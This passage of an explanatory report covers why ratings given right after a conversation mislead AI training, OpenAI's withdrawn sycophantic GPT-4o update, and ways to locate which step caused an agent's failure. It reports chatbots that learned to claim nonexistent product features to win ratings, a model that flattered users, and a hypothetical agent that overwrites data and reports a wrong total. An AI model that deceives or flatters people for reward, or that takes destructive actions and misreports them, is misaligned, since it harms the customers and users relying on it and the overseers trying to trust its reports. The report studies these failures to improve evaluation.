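- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

Someone who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 would therefore score 0.8.

Researchers trained some chatbots on ratings that customers, played by a large language model, gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the customers' real results fell below zero as the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. For other chatbots, a language model first simulated what happened next, such as the customer finding that the new television didn't have 8K resolution, and the rating came after that. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so exaggerating no longer raised the ratings. Both satisfaction and real results improved with this method.

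The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots. Participants rated it after deciding what to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
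| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are too close to show which chatbot is better, and if anything they are better for the one that left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The second chatbot does clearly better on all the other measures.

The purchase was easy to judge in hindsight because a single fact determined whether it was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. People who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so that rating might not reveal that a chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. Similarly, the bank never sees how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

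### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

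Tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before the launch measured sycophancy. The company went with the users' reactions and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

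This is weaker evidence about early ratings than the chatbot experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of the ratings alone. The A/B test is more informative, because it relied on much the same kind of reaction as the new reward. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

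OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction takes time to measure, so OpenAI will still need an early measure that predicts it to decide on the next release.

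## Deciding which step counts as the cause

A misfiled email is itself the error, but a failed run may contain several errors. Before investigators can work out which of them caused the failure, they have to decide what counts as the cause. Researchers use at least five definitions of the step or steps that caused a failure, and each can give a different answer for the same run.

### A run with four suspects

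Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from this year's expense file and report the total. The folder holds two files, expenses.csv and expenses_final.csv, and nothing shows that the second is last year's. Four of the agent's eight steps matter:

- At step 2, it opens last year's file.
- At step 4, a program warns that the dates are from last year, and the agent ignores the warning.
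- At step 6, it saves its work as expenses.csv, which overwrites the only copy of this year's data.
- At step 8, it reports last year's total as this year's.

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have been enough, because the agent would then have saved and reported the right data. Saving under a new name at step 6 would still have left a wrong total in the report. Comparing the two files at step 8 would have been too late, because this year's data was already gone. Correcting both steps 6 and 8 would have worked.

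Suppose the developers also replay the run many times, letting the agent carry on from different points:

| Step | What the agent did | Would correcting only this step have saved the run? | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 80% |
| 2 | Opened last year's file | Yes | 60% |
| 4 | Ignored the date warning | Yes | 20% |
| 6 | Overwrote this year's file | No | 0% |
| 8 | Reported the wrong total | No | 0% |

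### Five definitions

The first mistake is the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time. Here that is step 4, because at step 2 the agent had no reason to prefer the other file. This definition helps judge whether the agent acted reasonably, but it doesn't show whether the mistake changed the outcome.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked four language models to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs of a coding agent, then restarted the agent just before and after each marked step. At 64 of the 95 steps they tested, the agent's estimated chance of success didn't fall. Each estimate came from as few as 16 restarts, so they may have missed some small falls. In 81% of the runs, the largest fall came at a step where the agent was only reading something. The rule that Rahman and colleagues use doesn't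 allow a plain read to be the first mistake, so the two approaches will often disagree.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error in a team of AI agents as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Here, that is step 2. This definition suits debugging because it finds the earliest point where one repair would have been enough. For example, the company could put the year in each file name. *ReCast* (2026), which uses a similar definition, adds that the other steps may also contain errors.

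Zhang and colleagues count an action as a possible cause only if a reviewer considers it a mistake, so a reviewer who excuses step 2 would choose step 4 instead. Reviewers who only read the log also have to imagine how the run would have gone with the mistake corrected. The three experts who labelled failures for the study were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that one correction must rescue the run, because failures often come from several errors together. They look for every step that was wrong given the task and the run so far, was not corrected later, and contributed to the failure. In the expense run these are steps 4, 6 and 8. A developer who wants a full list of repairs needs this set, since an agent that learns to heed date warnings may still overwrite files without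 a backup. The definition's main weakness is that it includes no test for whether a step contributed to the failure.

Leaving out corrected errors also helps when several agents work together. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) warns against treating everything after an error as invalid, because that would penalise agents that try to repair it.

The point of no return is the earliest step after which failure is certain, which here is step 6. No finite number of replays can prove that failure is certain, so Shen and colleagues require 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 15% from that step onwards. Twenty-four replays without a success meet this standard. The point of no return depends on the agent and on how many steps it has left, since a better agent might recover this year's data from a backup server. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) similarly breaks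 ties by choosing the step that first makes recovery hard or impossible.

This definition suits decisions about when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the point of no return would raise the agent's success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 53%, while restarting at the steps the language models marked would lower it by 3 to 8 points. The comparison assumes that nobody restarts a run that is going to succeed, which biases it towards the point of no return.

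The same replays also show how much each step lowered the chance of success. It fell by 20 points at step 2, 40 at step 4 and 20 at step 6, so these steps account for 25%, 50% and 25% of the loss. In 30 of the 47 failures that Shen and colleagues studied, no single step accounted for as much as half of the loss, which fits the gradual failures that Rahman and colleagues describe.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides blame in another way. Start with a run in which all four steps are right, then put the errors back one at a time in a random order. The error that turns success into failure takes the blame for that order, and its share is the average over all possible orders:

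share of step i = average of [F(earlier errors and i) − F(earlier errors)]

F is 1 if the run fails with those errors and 0 if it succeeds. The expense run fails if steps 2 and 4 are both wrong and at least one of steps 6 and 8 is wrong too. The four errors can be added one at a time in 24 orders. Steps 2 and 4 each change the result from success to failure in 10 of those orders, and steps 6 and 8 in 2 each. Their shares are therefore about 42%, 42%, 8% and 8%.

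*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows why it helps to average over the orders in which steps are redone when two errors cause a failure only together. In a simulated run with two such errors, each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides it afresh. Redoing either step alone lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, a fall of 70 points. These two falls add up to 140 points, but redoing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 91. Averaging over orders gave the two steps estimated Shapley shares of 44 and 45 points, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation, because 20 suspect steps have more than a million combinations, so Shah samples the orders at random.

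| Definition | Answer for the expense run | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | Step 4 | Judging conduct; training models to check steps |
| Decisive error | Step 2 | Debugging, to find the earliest sufficient repair |
| Uncorrected contributing errors | Steps 4, 6 and 8 | Debugging, to list everything that needs repair |
| Point of no return | Step 6 | Deciding when to stop or restart |
| Shapley value | 42% each for steps 2 and 4; 8% each for steps 6 and 8 | Training on every step; dividing a cost |

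Liability usually requires finding that someone acted unreasonably and that the act caused the harm. Step 4 meets both conditions. Step 2 was a cause, but it wasn't unreasonable. Whether step 6 was a cause depends on which harm is in question. Correcting it alone wouldn't have prevented the wrong total, but it would have saved this year's file.

### When correcting one error changes nothing

Under the but-for test used in law, an act caused a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. Steps 6 and 8 both fail this test, because once the agent had ignored the warning, either one was enough to produce a wrong result. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) makes the general point that when separate sets of causes are each sufficient, no member of any set is a but-for cause. A reviewer who relied on the test would conclude that neither step mattered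 and leave both errors in the system.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) offers a way around this problem. It describes a situation using variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others, then applies the but-for test under certain hypothetical changes to other variables. If step 8 had been right, the outcome would have depended on step 6, so step 6 can count as a cause. By the same reasoning, step 8 can too.

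Allowing every hypothetical change would make almost anything a cause, and the difficulty lies in deciding which ones to permit. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, permits only one kind, which is to hold other facts as they actually were. A set of events X is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
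2. Some change to X would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with certain other facts held as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Each is a cause if the fire needed both, but if either was enough, the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. In the expense run, step 2 and step 4 are each a cause of the wrong total, while steps 6 and 8 are a cause only as a pair. A developer can use this distinction to tell which errors are worth repairing on their own and which have to be repaired together.

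Holding facts fixed also helps when one error pre-empts another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar argument shows that Billy's throw is a cause.

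The argument requires a model that includes which rock hit the bottle. If the model includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, Suzy's throw can't be distinguished from Billy's. Similarly, an agent's log may record two errors and a failure but not which error took effect first. Halpern and Pearl accept that every verdict depends on the chosen model. They consider this a strength because people can then argue about which model describes the situation better. Halpern also concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one.

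### What happens after the correction

Whether a step counts as the cause also depends on how the run continues after that step is corrected. Suppose again that the error is at step 6, and the agent instead saves its work under a new name. If every later action stays as recorded, the run still fails. Zhang and colleagues instead correct the later actions too, including step 8, and the run succeeds. A third option is to let the agent continue by itself, in which case it might notice the second file and succeed 40% of the time.

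Letting the agent carry on is the most realistic of the three, but it can identify harmless steps as the cause. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest step whose replacement can lead to success, with all later steps generated afresh. In the expense run, starting again from step 1 succeeds 80% of the time, so this definition selects step 1, where the agent only listed the folder. Shah points out that redoing an early step also redoes every later one, including those that caused the failure. He proposes choosing the latest step at which a new decision still makes a detectable difference. That is step 6, because the agent has a 20% chance of success just before it and none afterwards.

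Replays show how often a correction works, but not necessarily whether it would have worked in a particular run. In the library example, version A succeeds 90% of the time and B 30%. If a run with B failed, the probability that A would have succeeded in the same circumstances could be anything from 86% to 100%, depending on how much the two versions' failures overlap. More runs with A and B wouldn't narrow this range. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) notes that different models can match all the known probabilities and still disagree about such cases, so a claim about causes may rest partly on the choice of model.

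### Blame among several agents

When several agents share a task, each reacts to what the others do. Triantafyllou and colleagues use two stories about poison to show that ignoring these reactions leads to odd conclusions about what caused the outcome.

In the first story, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and poisons it at the second only if it isn't already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. Preventing the death would mean changing both decisions, so the but-for test strangely treats poisoning the water the first time and leaving it alone the second time as a joint cause. In the second story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. Putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim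 if the assassin had still poisoned the wine, but the assassin would have switched to the water.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add the condition that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined version of events. Otherwise the action is a reaction to the change and belongs to the background conditions. They also require the cause and its background conditions together to contain nothing unnecessary. Under these rules, the only cause is the first poisoning in one story and the assassin's choice in the other.

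In a card game called Goofspiel, with 12 actions per game, most games had at least 13 actual causes under Halpern's definition. Correcting for the two problems could change the players' degrees of responsibility considerably. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method of calculating responsibility. Searching for causes also takes a lot of computation, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a form of tree search to reduce it.

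Once the causes are known, there are several ways to assign degrees of blame. Suppose three agents carried out the expense task, with a reader doing steps 2 and 4, an editor doing step 6 and a reporter doing step 8.

| Method | Reader | Editor | Reporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, divided among steps | 83% | 8% | 8% | 100% |
| Shapley value, divided among agents | 67% | 17% | 17% | 100% |
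| Banzhaf index | 75% | 25% | 25% | 125% |
| Chockler–Halpern responsibility | 100% | 50% | 50% | 200% |

Counting the reader's two errors as one lowers its share from 83% to 67%, so the parties to a dispute would first have to agree on what counts as one error. The Banzhaf index is the share of combinations of the other agents' errors in which adding this agent's errors turns success into failure. The Chockler–Halpern method finds the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the failure and that includes a change by this agent, then gives the agent its share of that set. The method calculates each agent's degree of responsibility separately, so the degrees needn't add up to 100%.

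That method can assign less responsibility to a more persistent agent. An assassin who would have tried again is only 50% responsible, because preventing the death takes two changes, while one who would have tried only once is 100% responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by leaving the agent's own background actions out of the count. An earlier paper, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), found that the Shapley value doesn't always give agents an incentive to perform better and that the Banzhaf index may assign them too much blame. The paper's own alternative avoids both problems but assigns too little blame.

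### Bad decisions and bad luck

Step 2 was bad luck, but a reviewer who knows that the total was wrong may still think the agent should have been more careful. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested how strongly results affect such judgements. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the descriptions were otherwise identical.

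Each student saw both versions of every case, spaced well apart. Students preferred the successful version in 44% of the matched pairs and the failed version in 9%. Of eight students asked afterwards, seven said that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven also showed the bias.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the odds. People rated decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 earned a rating of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when the gamble was declined. Taking the $200 earned 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

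Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a wider gap than in the original. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt and counts it as successful. The bias also appeared among the minority of participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count. When asked whether to take the outcome into account, participants gave average answers between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Much of the gap may therefore reflect a belief that outcomes should count, rather than a failure to apply a standard that participants share with the researchers.

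The argument against judging a decision by its result is that nobody knows the result when making the decision. Judging the expense agent this way would also excuse step 4 in every run where the agent ignored a warning and no harm followed. If developers trained the agent on those judgments, it could learn that warnings don't matter.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can still be useful evidence when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Suppose half of an agent's choices are careful and fail 10% of the time, while the other half are careless and fail 50% of the time. If the reviewer can't tell them apart, a failure raises the probability that the choice was careless from 50% to 83%. But if the reviewer can see from the log that the agent checked everything it could, the failure is not further evidence of carelessness.

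A reviewer can also learn from outcomes how likely a choice is to fail. One failure after opening expenses_final.csv proves little, but 50 would show that the file names are misleading. The agent would still not be at fault for the first failure, though the developers might be at fault by the fiftieth.

Researchers have argued about how much of judging decisions by their outcomes counts as bias. Hershey and Baron later criticised studies of such judgements for failing to establish that they were biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rested on faulty logic and that researchers can study how people use outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias.

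The simplest precaution when reviewing an agent's log is to hide the result from the reviewer. Shen and colleagues had one person label 40 runs without knowing which had succeeded, and that person found a mistake in only one of the ten successes. The reviewer can then learn the outcome and look again. If the outcome changes their verdict on a step, they should be able to point to something the agent knew at the time that they overlooked in the first review.

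## Finding the responsible step

Investigators who have defined the cause know what to look for, but they still have to find it in a log that may run to hundreds of steps. The simplest approach is to have a language model read the whole log, which takes thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. Restarting the agent at a suspect step gives much better evidence but can take millions of tokens. Other methods show the model less of the log or pick out suspicious steps before the model reads anything, and some use fewer tokens than reading the whole log.

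Most tests of these methods check whether they find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Human annotators usually decide which step that was, without trying the correction.

### Reading the log with a language model

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who proposed this definition, also built the benchmark Who&When (2025). It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In 126 of them, which average 9 steps, software generated the team. In the other 58, which average 52 steps, people designed it. The researchers tested three ways for a language model to find the decisive error:

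- It reads the whole log at once and names a step.
- It reads step by step from the beginning and stops at the first step it judges to be the error.
- It decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The early scores are now out of date. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested all three with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* GPT-4o named the right step in 15–22% of the short runs and 5–14% of the long ones.

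Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran the three procedures with newer models and counted the tokens. They also used LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, they got these results:

| Procedure | Right step, Who&When | Tokens per run | Right step, LongRCA | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 9.8% | 8,200 | 1.1% | 52,300 |
| Step by step | 30.4% | 32,000 | 8.3% | 367,800 |
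| Halving | 28.3% | 15,300 | 3.5% | 114,700 |
| CoLFA | 46.7% | 7,100 | 23.6% | 22,000 |

CoLFA, their own method, shows the model only part of the log. On Who&When, the model also received the correct answer to the task, which someone debugging a real failure may not have.

A model that reads the whole log often gets close without naming the exact step. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.2 named the right step in 18% of Who&When runs and came within three steps in 69%. The 69% is less impressive than it sounds because, in a nine-step run, always guessing the middle step gets within three steps of the right one in seven of the nine possible cases. Reading the whole log is more useful for finding the responsible agent, which GLM-5.3-Flash named correctly in 61% of runs.

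A model that checks the log step by step tends to stop too early. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it has only a 30% chance of getting past the first 59. Halving requires the model to read about twice the length of the log, and the search can't recover once a wrong answer leads it into the wrong half. A 128-step run takes seven halvings, so a model that answers correctly 85% of the time reaches the right step in 32% of runs. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, halving found the right step in none of the 1,140 LongRCA runs.

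Stronger models find the responsible step more often. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 each found the right step in just over half of the short Who&When runs and 36% of the long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the long runs, 39%, but the test included only 28 of them, so it got just one more right than either of those models.

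A model can explain a failure convincingly and still pick the wrong step. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on 270 failed runs by agents that operate computer screens or simulated robots. The best score for locating the source of the failure was 41 out of 100, with partial credit for near misses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39 for location but 76 for the evidence it cited, so it often cited accurate evidence from the log for a wrong diagnosis. *VERSE* (2026), which re-executed recorded coding runs, likewise found that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step. A developer with hundreds of failures can therefore use log reading to sort them by type, and save more demanding methods for the types that matter most.

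### Narrowing the log first

One way to narrow the search through the log is to write down the constraints a run should satisfy and check each step against them. *AgentRx* (2026) does this with code where possible and with a language model otherwise. Another model then uses the violations to choose the decisive error.

In the earlier example of the expense file, one constraint might require every date in the agent's file to fall within this year, and another might forbid overwriting a file that has no copy. The first would flag step 2, where the agent opened last year's file, and the second would flag step 6, where it overwrote this year's. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, AgentRx found the right step in 36–40% of Who&When runs, depending on the model, compared with 15–18% for reading the whole log. AgentRx can only catch errors that violate a constraint that a person or model has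 written.

DeFA, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, looks at how each step uses earlier ones:

1. It links related steps, such as a request and its result, or a calculation and the earlier figure it uses.
2. A language model flags steps that may violate the task's requirements.
3. The model traces where each flagged step got its information and whether later steps used or corrected the result.
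4. It compares the candidates and chooses one.

In one Who&When run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12 an agent retrieved a correct table, at step 16 another agent overlooked one film in it, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The links show that step 19 only repeated the result of step 16, and that the table from step 12 contained the missing film. DeFA therefore identified step 16 as the error, as the annotators had.

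DeFA found the right step in 49–53% of Who&When runs, using about nine calls to the model per run. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but hid the links between them, its accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 53% to 40%, so part of the gain comes from the links and not just from having fewer steps to consider. In 17% of the runs, the annotated step wasn't among the candidates. On runs of 33 steps or more, DeFA's accuracy was only 17%.

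CoLFA takes less compute because it finds the links with fixed rules. It traces back from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers, names or phrases that recur in several steps. The model then receives those steps in detail and the rest in outline, and answers in a single call. CoLFA was only 2 to 3 points more accurate than the next best method, but it used 66–90% fewer tokens. On the long LongRCA runs, the step it picked was still off by an average of 35 steps.

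### Learning what steps normally look like

Labelling the responsible step in thousands of failed runs takes a lot of work, but checking whether a run succeeded is often easy, so several methods learn from outcomes alone.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that learns from successful runs. It trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct the steps in those runs, so the network does worst on steps unlike those it has seen. DuoTrace passes the most unusual 20% of steps, along with the steps directly connected to them, to a language model. The model still has to pick out the responsible step, because an unusual step may be sound. Adding this filter to six existing methods raised their accuracy on Who&When by an average of 7.7 points. GPT-5 gained the most, going from 16% to 30%.

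SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, learns from failed runs. It uses the internal activations of a small open model as the model reads the log. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the activations mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP gives a high error score to steps that fit the usual patterns poorly.

A score like this tends to blame too late a step, because the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. One wrong click, for example, can lead to a page of error messages and several failed retries. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination and correct for it by passing part of each score back to earlier steps:

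final score = own score + γ × average score of the later steps that draw on it

SOAP adds to each step's score a weighted average of the later steps' scores, multiplied by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Later steps get more weight if they draw more heavily on the earlier step, which SOAP estimates from the model's attention to the earlier step when processing the later one. Suppose a wrong click scores 0.6 and a failed retry, the last step of the run, scores 0.8. With γ = 0.5, the click's score rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0 and the retry's stays at 0.8. The correction works less well when there is a long series of retries, because the steps that follow the middle retries raise their scores too.

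With a nine-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the responsible step in 48% of the short Who&When runs and 34% of the long ones. It still needs some step labels, because the researchers used a labelled fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

Zheng and colleagues also looked inside models, but they used step labels to train a simple classifier on the activations of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The classifier found the responsible step in 48% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. They conclude that the model contains the information but does not output it. The classifier may instead have learned how errors tend to look in this benchmark. *ReCast* found that raw activations separate the responsible step from the others poorly, and had to train a further network on labelled failures.

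If the agent's own model is open, a developer may be able to estimate the advantage of each action without any extra training. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the probability of an action before and after reinforcement learning:

advantage = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β (beta) is a positive constant that depends on the training. If training raised an action's probability from 2% to 10%, the logarithm is +1.6. A drop from 10% to 2% gives −1.6 and makes the action a suspect. The formula is exact only if training found the best policy for its objective. If training taught the agent to prefer the wrong library version, that choice would get a good score. The method also needs both versions of the model, and most developers don't release the earlier one.

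### Replay

An investigator can test a diagnosis directly by replay. They restore the state just before the suspect step, then let the agent continue several times from the original action and several times from a corrected one. The difference between the two success rates estimates how much the original action lowered the chance of success.

The replays with the original action are essential because some runs would succeed on a second try anyway. In the library example, runs with the bad version B still succeed 30% of the time, so one success after switching to version A is weak evidence that version B caused the failure.

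If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of replays needed on each side is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

| Success with the original action | Success with the correction | Replays per side |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 7 |
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 70% | 80% | 290 |

For the first row, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.09) / 0.36, or about 6.5 replays per side. It underestimates the number needed when samples are this small, and an exact test needs about 12 per side. The coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured averaged 426,000 tokens, so 24 full runs would use about 10 million tokens and 580 would use nearly 250 million. Replays that start late in a run use fewer tokens, but even so, replay is practical mainly for steps that did a lot of damage and is rarely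 worthwhile for those that lowered the success rate by a few points.

Testing many suspected steps also produces false positives. Testing ten harmless steps at a 5% threshold each gives about a 40% chance of flagging at least one.

Replay can also find the responsible step when the investigator has no suspect. In a 64-step run, the investigator restarts the agent from the middle without changing anything. If the agent succeeds about as often as it does from the start, the damage came later; otherwise, it came earlier. Repeating this test on the half that contains the damage narrows the search to one step in six rounds. The method works best when a single step caused most of the damage, which was true of only a minority of the failures that Shen and colleagues replayed.

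*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to score 13 language models as investigators. Each model read 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from a simulated back office and proposed one replacement action per run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action. The study included only failures that the agent rarely recovered from on its own. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points, but no difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

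They also deleted or shortened any free text in the replacement action, so that an investigator couldn't give the agent a plan for the rest of the task. Developers who replay their own runs need the same precaution, since a correction that contains the answer will make the run succeed from almost any step. Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work without being made at the earliest cause. In the expense run, a correction at step 4 would have worked as well as one at step 2.

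A replay is reliable only if it restores the original state completely. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored five copies of each of 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. The copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem, so the investigator has to compare an unedited replay with the original run.

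The experiment used no language model, and the final result was the same in all 24 states, so it doesn't show how often imperfect restoration leads to a wrong diagnosis. An investigator needs to reproduce a run's random events exactly to find out whether that particular run would have succeeded, but not to estimate average success rates.

Testing whether a change in what the agent sees affects a single decision doesn't require a full replay. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed, changes only what the agent can see at one decision, and compares the decisions it then makes. This takes much less computation than finishing every run, but it doesn't show whether the run then succeeds.

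### Separating wrong decisions from bad luck

A robot can make the right decision and still drop a cup. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot training method that uses replay to distinguish bad decisions from bad luck.

After a run fails in a simulator, MAGMA-GEN gives a language model the task's current goal and rules, and the model guesses which decision was wrong. It also suggests an action to replace that decision or to add after it. The simulator returns to the same state, tries the suggestion and lets the robot's policy continue. Disturbances such as a slipping grasp are the same in every version compared, so a suggestion can't look better just because the gripper happened to hold the second time. MAGMA-GEN keeps an example for training only if the action leads to success from that state.

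Suppose the robot tries to pick up a cup, the grasp fails, and it then carries out the placing movement with an empty gripper. The attempt to grasp was sound and failed through bad luck, so the wrong decision was to go on to the placing movement. Replacing that movement with another attempt to grasp can rescue the run.

The language model had information the robot lacked, but only 55% of its 3,114 suggestions led to better results when the simulator tried them. When Bernat and colleagues trained a policy on the suggestions without testing them first, it recovered from 5% of the failures in a separate test, compared with 26% when they kept only examples that had worked. This is strong evidence for checking such diagnoses before acting on them, although it comes from one set of simulated tasks. When the disturbances are held fixed, a suggestion may also work only because it avoids a particular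 disturbance. Repeating the comparison with new disturbances would reveal this.

### When replay is impossible

MAGMA-GEN depends on a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Outside a simulator, this is often impossible. Nobody can unsend an email or go back and change the treatment a patient received last month. A website may have changed since the run, and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

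An investigator can sometimes use recorded responses in place of the outside world, but only until the agent requests something that wasn't recorded. The investigator can also compare the results of other runs that faced the same choice, as in the table of 600 runs with library versions A and B. Like other estimates from past records, this comparison can mislead, for example if the agent chose B mainly on harder tasks.

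Without either option, the diagnosis remains a hypothesis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. A developer can still act on the diagnosis when the repair is easy and harmless, such as adding the year to a file name.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that a method can score well on the benchmark Who&When Pro without checking the run. The developers of Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, planted one error in each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at a single step.

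Finding such an error should require comparing steps. In one run, the agent declares that a book is ready to put in its place, and only an earlier step shows that it never found the book. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that uses only the word counts of a single step, without the task or any other step. It found the planted error in all 311 runs by one agent, giving the most weight to common words such as "already", "so" and "now". GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 59%. On 3,276 runs by another agent, the classifier found 95%. Some planted errors may be obvious even out of context, and the audit can't distinguish these from errors the classifier found through traces left by the planting.

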